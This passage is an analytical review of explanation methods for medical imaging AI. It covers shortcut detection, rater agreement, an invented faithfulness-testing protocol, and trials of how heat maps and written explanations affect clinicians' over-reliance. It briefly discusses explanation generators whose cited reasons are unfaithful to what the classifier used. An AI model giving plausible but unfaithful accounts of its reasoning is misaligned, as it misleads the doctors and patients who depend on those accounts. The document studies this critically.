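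Networks trained on X-rays with a box over the lungs blacked out reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using more than these facts. Some of what they used may be real signs of disease rather than shortcuts, because the heart lies outside the lung outlines and fluid around the lungs can too. But nobody knows exactly what the networks used, so nobody can score an explanation of them as right or wrong.

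The type of shortcut also affects which tools can find it. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, an earlier study found that faint noise spread over an image shows up in a network's early layers, while a small coloured square shows up in later ones. Grad-CAM's coarse maps come from the last of these layers, so they are badly suited to finding the noise. The noise also covers the whole image, so no heat map can usefully outline it.

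Tests with planted shortcuts are most useful when a method fails them. A method that misses an obvious hospital tag is unlikely to find a subtle difference between scanners, but a method's success in finding the tag is only weak evidence that it would find the scanner difference.

### When radiologists disagree

A test that removes a consolidation from an X-ray requires someone to decide that there is one. Radiologists often disagree about this, and simple agreement rates can hide how much. Suppose two radiologists read 200 X-rays. Both see a consolidation in 20, neither sees one in 150, and each is the only one to see it in 15 others. They agree on 85% of the X-rays, but on only 20 of the 50 in which at least one of them sees a consolidation.

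Most of that agreement is about normal lungs. Each radiologist reports a consolidation in 35 of the 200, or 17.5%, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 0.175² + 0.825² = 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both radiologists saw a consolidation in only 40% of the 50 X-rays in which at least one of them did.

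Real readers have similar trouble. In the *RoentMod* study, the two readers judged lung nodules and emphysema inconsistently. Overall, nodules appeared in 70% of the edits meant to add them, and emphysema in 76%. The researchers dropped both findings from their later experiments. On the CheXpert outlines, the benchmark radiologists did worse than Grad-CAM for consolidation, a result that reflects the difficulty of outlining a consolidation at least as much as the quality of Grad-CAM.

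Extracting labels from reports with software adds further errors. A radiologist comparing an X-ray with an earlier one may write only "unchanged", so the software can't extract the finding from that report. Sourget and colleagues excluded the PadChest images with that label. Software may also record a possible diagnosis as a definite one, as it did at Mount Sinai, and a finding may be present even if the report doesn't mention it.

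Labelling errors can make a real effect look smaller. If a fifth of the X-rays labelled "consolidation" do not show any, there is no consolidation to remove from them, and a true average effect of 0.10 will be measured as about 0.08. Labels taken from reports are even less useful for testing whether the consolidation is a sign of pneumonia if both labels come from the same report, as they did for XpertCausal.

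### A protocol for one explanation

Suppose a tool explains some of a classifier's pneumonia diagnoses with "because of the consolidation", and a hospital wants to know whether the consolidation did cause the classifier to make them. The following invented protocol combines the controls that the studies above used or lacked.

1. Decide in advance how large an effect would justify the word "because". Here, removing the consolidation has to lower the score by at least 0.15 more than a control edit does.
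2. Collect 200 X-rays for which the tool cites the consolidation. Collect another 200 that also show a consolidation and receive a pneumonia diagnosis, but for which the tool cites something else. Use hospitals that did not supply training data, and include wrong diagnoses.
3. Have three radiologists mark any consolidation without seeing the classifier's output. Use the majority's judgment, report kappa, and repeat the analysis for the X-rays on which all three agree.
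4. Make several edited copies of each X-ray. In one, replace every consolidation with healthy-looking lung, in both lungs if necessary, since either might be enough for the diagnosis. In the control, use the same software to redraw an equally large area of lung that has no consolidation. In two more, erase any printed text, alone and together with the consolidation.
5. Remove the consolidation again by a different method, such as pasting in the same area from the patient's earlier X-ray. Data alone cannot settle what this patient's healthy lung would look like, so the result should not depend on one editor's answer.
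6. Mix the edited X-rays with real ones and have the radiologists check whether the consolidation is gone and whether anything else has changed. Discard failed edits before anyone sees the classifier's scores.
7. Run the classifier on the copies. For each X-ray, the effect is the score after the control edit minus the score after removing the consolidation.

Before trusting the result, the researchers should run the same protocol on two other classifiers, one known to rely on a planted label and one known to rely on the consolidation. If the protocol's results don't distinguish the two, they will provide little information about the hospital's classifier.

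The 200 cases come from a standard formula. Suppose the effect varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the researchers want to detect an average that differs from 0.15 by 0.05. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they need

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 196

If a third of the edits are likely to fail, the study should start with 300 X-rays in each group to leave 200 usable cases per group. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.035 on either side of each group's average, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 between the groups.

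When a model answers only yes or no, researchers can use McNemar's test to compare how often each edit changes the answer. *CheXthought* uses this test to compare models on 300 X-rays with the relevant region blacked out. Suppose that, of 200 answers, 34 change only after the consolidation is removed and 10 change only after the control edit. The test statistic is (34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 13.1, which is highly significant. But the net difference is 24 answers, or 12%, so a significant result can still leave most of the answers unexplained.

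For written explanations, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* gives a model 1 point for an edited image if its answer is consistent with the edit and its new explanation reflects the edit, and 0 otherwise. If the edit removes a consolidation, a model that stops reporting pneumonia but still describes the consolidation would score 0. For a concept bottleneck model, researchers can also set the consolidation score to zero, but this tests only the step from findings to diagnosis.

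Several results are possible for the hospital's classifier:

| Average effect of removing the consolidation | What follows |
|---|---|
| 0.08 when the tool cites it (interval 0.045 to 0.115) | The explanation is refuted as a general claim, because the whole interval is below 0.15 |
| 0.22 when the tool cites it, 0.21 when it does not | The classifier uses consolidations, but the tool cannot tell when |
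| 0.22 when the tool cites it, 0.05 when it does not | The explanation passes |
| 0.22 with one removal method, 0.03 with the other | The result depends on the editing, so the test is inconclusive |

An explanation that passes may still be incomplete. If erasing the printed text lowers the score by 0.50, the text affects the score more than the consolidation does, and the explanation should mention it. The averages also don't establish that the explanation is true for a particular patient. To test that, the hospital has to make the same edits to that patient's X-ray. If erasing the consolidation lowers the score no more than the control edit does, the explanation is refuted for that patient, however well the tool did on the other 200.

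## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Even an explanation that accurately describes why the model made its prediction helps patients only if it leads doctors to better decisions. The usual hope is that doctors will check the explanation. If an AI reports pneumonia because of a consolidation, a doctor can look for the consolidation and reject the diagnosis if there isn't one.

How much it helps a doctor to check for the finding an AI cites depends on whether that finding is missing more often when the diagnosis is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an AI reports pneumonia in 100 patients, and 70 of them have it. The consolidation it cites is present in 63 of those 70 but in only 6 of the other 30. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis only when the consolidation is present correctly accepts 63 diagnoses and correctly rejects 24, so is right about 87 patients, compared with 70 for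 a doctor who accepts every diagnosis.

Now suppose a text generator writes the explanations and has learned to cite something visible in the image, regardless of what the classifier relied on. The cited finding is present in 68 of the 70 patients with pneumonia and in 27 of the 30 without. The same check now leads to 68 + 3 = 71 correct decisions, only one more than without the check. It also gives the doctor an apparently good reason to believe 27 wrong diagnoses.

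### What a study has to measure

Average accuracy can make a useless explanation look good. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. Doctors follow 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If an explanation persuades them to follow 90% of both, their accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, although they are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

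When the AI is right, the doctors' accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but when it is wrong, their accuracy falls from 20% to 10%. Following an AI when it is wrong is called over-reliance, or automation bias. To detect it, a study needs many wrong AI diagnoses and a comparison group that sees the same diagnoses without explanations.

Few studies have examined how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly. Most of those in neither of the last two columns found mixed effects or no effect.

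| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Trust is a poor substitute for the measure in the last row, because trusting a wrong diagnosis more is a bad result. Self-reported understanding can also be unreliable. In one of the better studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood what the AI showed them.

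### Heat maps and boxes

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray.

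Each clinician read two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, as Physician's Weekly reports. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not prevent this drop. At those rates, for clinicians who saw no heat maps, the standard model's benefit would disappear if about one prediction in five came from a biased model (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20).

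The failure is striking because these heat maps revealed the bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted low bone density, which is common in old people and has nothing to do with pneumonia. That would be useful to someone auditing the model. But a clinician diagnosing a patient has to realise that a bright patch over the bones indicates a problem with the model, and then discount a prediction that may look reasonable for an 80-year-old. Jabbour also points out that clinicians need to understand what an explanation means.

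A 2024 experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two other kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area of a chest X-ray, and the rest saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the diagnosis. Each physician read eight X-rays, six with correct AI advice and two with wrong advice.

| AI advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical examples |
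|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the first row was significant, but the difference in the second was not. Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice (about 19 seconds, compared with 23) and were quicker to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This closely resembles the invented doctors who simply agree more often, but each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, which is too few to be sure. The study also had no group without explanations. Radiologists created its "AI" explanations, so the study could measure how physicians respond to good-looking explanations but not whether a real model's explanations deserve that response.

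Other results for heat maps in the review by Ud Din and colleagues are mostly disappointing. When 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI, the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement, and 31% of the decisions they changed because of the explanations got worse. In an emergency department that used an AI with heat maps during the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

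The review also discusses two experiments that are not among its 51 studies. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on the AI, with or without numerical details. In the other, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This weakens the case for relying on doctors to catch unsafe advice by checking the explanations.

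### Written reasons

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. Its 85 participants were mainly doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with a one-sentence explanation, or with both. A generator trained on MIMIC-NLE, the collection of explanations taken from radiology reports, produced the sentences. The AI was right in 70% of cases.

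Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct about the X-ray. These ratings do not measure faithfulness, and a sentence can be correct even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Across all cases, accuracy was similar in the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a sentence were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The most dangerous combination was a wrong diagnosis with a mostly correct sentence, which described a finding that was really there. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

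The persuasiveness of sentences also helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Accuracy was then 6.6 points higher with sentences than with heat maps, because participants accepted bad sentences more readily than bad heat maps. When good explanations accompanied right diagnoses and bad ones accompanied wrong diagnoses, combining a sentence with a heat map worked best, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. Many of these differences barely reach statistical significance, and the researchers made many comparisons, so their exact sizes are uncertain. It is still plausible that explanations help doctors if they are better for right diagnoses than for wrong ones, and that a generator that writes equally good sentences for both removes that signal.

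Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, are more optimistic about text explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and had them all diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three had advice from GPT-4, an older multimodal model, each in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

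| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point change was significantly different from zero. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes.

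The study's figures give little support to that part of the argument. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Showing the reasoning does look much safer than showing the list of five, but so does giving no reasons. The step-by-step advice was also right more often, because asking GPT-4 to reason changed its answers. With only 20 patients, one more correct answer raises accuracy by five percentage points.

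To remove this advantage, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the diagnosis only and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. The researchers fairly point out that this excludes the patients for whom the advice mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. But the step-by-step advice was wrong for only four patients. The experiment is good evidence that the format of advice affects how radiologists use it, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helps them catch errors.

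### Named findings

Explanations made of findings should be the easiest to check. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents an AI that looks for the features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. It reports melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. Like the concept bottleneck models described earlier, it reaches the diagnosis through the findings it names. It also outlines the areas of skin where it detected them. To train it, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images.

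The clinicians in the study diagnosed lesions in three phases, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for melanomas and for harmless moles.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
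| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The 116 clinicians who completed the last two phases became 12% more confident in their own diagnoses when they saw explanations, and their trust in the AI rose by 18%. Their accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by about five points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9, so this could be chance. Because the explanations always came last, some of the extra confidence may come from familiarity with the task.

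Another result suggests that the clinicians did not use all the information on the screen. In the last phase, the screen also showed which AI predictions were uncertain, but their average trust on a ten-point scale was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), had a better result. It tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, a significant difference. Their eyes also stopped at more places when they disagreed with the AI, which may mean that they were checking. The two studies suggest that explanations through findings have a small benefit for dermatologists. The first study also found that clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions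 under magnification tended to gain more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak (0.2). This makes sense because clinicians need to recognise a finding, such as a grey pattern, to check whether it is present.

### What the averages hide

The 0.9-point average in the first melanoma study covers 52 clinicians who did better with explanations, 34 who did worse and 30 who did the same. With roughly 15 images per clinician, many of these differences must be due to chance.

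The ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues is more informative about individuals because each participant read 65 images at each of three stages. Nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor estimated fetal age first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of training images, as a sonographer might compare a fetus with one they had seen at 30 weeks.

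The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop was not significant. Individual participants reacted differently to the explanations. One participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% before seeing explanations to 98% afterward, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate at both stages. Some participants' estimates became worse.

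Age, clinical experience and opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, nor did anything else the researchers knew beforehand. Participants who said afterward that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved (the correlation between perceived help and change in error was −0.74). A hospital could use this by letting clinicians try a tool with and without explanations and keeping records of both. But ten participants are too few to rely on the correlation, especially as other studies have found that clinicians are poor judges of whether explanations help them.

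The researchers also counted how often participants relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. Participants did so for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again not a significant change. In the last stage, they relied on the model too little more often than too much. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. However, sonographers do not normally judge age by eye, and doctors may defer less to a model on a task they know well.

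### What clinicians prefer

In two studies, clinicians' preferences among explanation formats did not match their performance. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants ranked sentences first on average and heat maps last, below no explanation at all. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with sentences, although both used the same classifier. When the classifier was wrong, sentences misled them most. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists considered all three formats about equally helpful, although they followed wrong advice at least twice as often with the list of five.

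In 18 of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, clinicians compared explanations directly, and 14 of those studies found a clear preference. Five gastroenterologists preferred explanations based on findings to heat maps. Ten radiologists who read prostate MRI disliked every pixel-based method they saw, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In a study of 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast cancer, adding detail to the simplest display made the explanations harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, without changing trust.

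### Which type works best

The review finds that heat maps and similar methods, which appeared in 37 of the 51 studies, improve clinicians' opinions of an AI more reliably than they improve clinicians' decisions. It considers explanations made of examples or findings more promising, because they make clinicians compare and deliberate.

The evidence for this is thin, though it may turn out to be right. The best study of examples is the GANterfactual experiment by Mertes and colleagues, in which edited X-rays scored higher than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Its 118 participants were not medical experts, although the review includes them in its total of 861 clinicians. Two smaller studies tested clinicians' decisions. In one, 16 participants saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other had only ten participants, who saw evidence for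 and against each diagnosis. This improved their accuracy and made their trust better matched to the AI's performance. Presenting the case against a diagnosis is attractive because it gives doctors something to disagree with.

In the review's largest study of explanations made of findings, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound useful about three-quarters of the time, which is again a measure of opinion. In prostate MRI, seven readers scored lesions more accurately with findings they could interact with, while heat maps had not helped ten radiologists detect lesions. The studies differed in design, so the type of explanation is only one possible reason for the different results.

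The review also wrongly lists one study among the failures of heat maps. In that study, explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones, but the explanations were typical examples and scores for named findings, the two types the review favours.

The review also leaves out the experiments with biased AI, boxes, written explanations and the first melanoma system, although all four appeared before its search ended in November 2025. Together they had 878 participants, more than the 51 included studies combined. Adding them would strengthen the case that explanations can increase over-reliance, and would make named findings look less impressive. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk.

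### A convincing reason that is not the model's

A vague heat map gives a doctor little to check, but a doctor can check a sentence such as "pneumonia, because of a consolidation in the right lower lobe" in seconds. On the invented X-ray, the doctor will find the consolidation and probably feel that they have confirmed the AI's reasoning, even though the score came mostly from the scanner's label.

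This patient has pneumonia, so no harm follows. Harm occurs when the next patient has the same label but a consolidation caused by bleeding. The classifier reports pneumonia because of the label, the sentence cites the consolidation, and the doctor sees that consolidation on the image. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the label and might have prompted a second look, though the experiment with biased AI gives reason not to count on that.

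The evidence that sentences are more likely than heat maps to persuade doctors to accept wrong diagnoses comes mainly from Kayser and colleagues, who tested non-specialists with one kind of explanation generator. None of the experiments compared faithful and unfaithful explanations with the same medical content. Such a comparison would be odd to run on doctors, because they cannot tell which of two identical sentences is true of the model. Someone else has to test whether an explanation is faithful before doctors see it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's explanation may be unfaithful to its decision, in which case it is little help in verifying how the model reached that decision.

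Heat maps can also mislead clinicians. Chanda and colleagues describe how a dermatologist who sees a highlighted corner of a lesion will look there, find a sign of melanoma and assume that the AI used it. A map that highlights nothing of medical interest leaves the doctor puzzled, which can be useful. This may be why adding a heat map to a written explanation reduced over-reliance in the X-ray experiment, although the researchers did not test this.

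A simple precaution is to drop the word "because" from untested explanations. "There may be a consolidation in the right lower lobe" is a claim only about the patient, so a doctor can check all of it. The statement can be useful even if the classifier never used the consolidation.

### Testing instead of explaining

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that medicine should put less weight on explanations of single cases and more on testing how well a model performs. Nicolson and colleagues quote them as proposing "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to achieve the goals people have for explainability. Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and external validation tests it elsewhere. As Chanda and colleagues describe the argument, such testing can address doubts about a model's reliability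 without the problems that explanations bring, such as confirmation bias.

In an experiment with biased AI, hundreds of clinicians failed to correct for a model that predicted pneumonia in everyone over 80, even when a heat map showed the mistake. A statistician who compared the model's false positive rates in older and younger patients would have found the bias without heat maps.

Chanda and colleagues agree that testing is important, but reply that doctors are responsible for the diagnosis and that informed doctors will be wary of a system whose reasoning they can't follow. An accurate AI is no help if doctors ignore it, which is a reason to want explanations that increase trust. Their explanations did increase trust, but the extra trust did not go mainly to correct diagnoses, which weakens the argument.

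Another reply is that good test results can hide a shortcut. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables in a large patient database. A priest's visit turned out to be a strong predictor. The model could do well in testing as long as priests kept visiting the dying, but fail when a hospital changed its visiting rules. The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave's team examined had a similar weakness, and testing at new hospitals exposed only some of it.

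This is a strong argument for giving explanations to auditors. The people who found the priest were studying a model before anyone relied on it, so they had time to question it and no patient waiting. Ghassemi's team can accept this and still object to showing a heat map with every scan, and current evidence favors their position on bedside use. But test results describe groups, and a doctor has to decide about one patient. An explanation that reliably looked worse when the diagnosis was wrong would help with that decision in a way that average accuracy cannot, and the experiments with written explanations and similar cases suggest this is possible.

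### What the rules ask for

European and American rules call for transparency in general terms, without prescribing a heat map, a list of findings or any other format. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Developers must make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of over-reliance. These duties do not apply yet; they were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The EU's data protection regulation also has rules on automated decisions, but they mainly concern decisions made without a human, and most imaging AI advises a doctor. Chanda and colleagues read the regulation more broadly, writing that it already requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable. In the US, the Food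 and Drug Administration regulates imaging AI as medical device software. Malcom and Smith report that its guidance to developers called for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. The clinicians in the Michigan experiment had that opportunity, but it did not protect them from the biased models.
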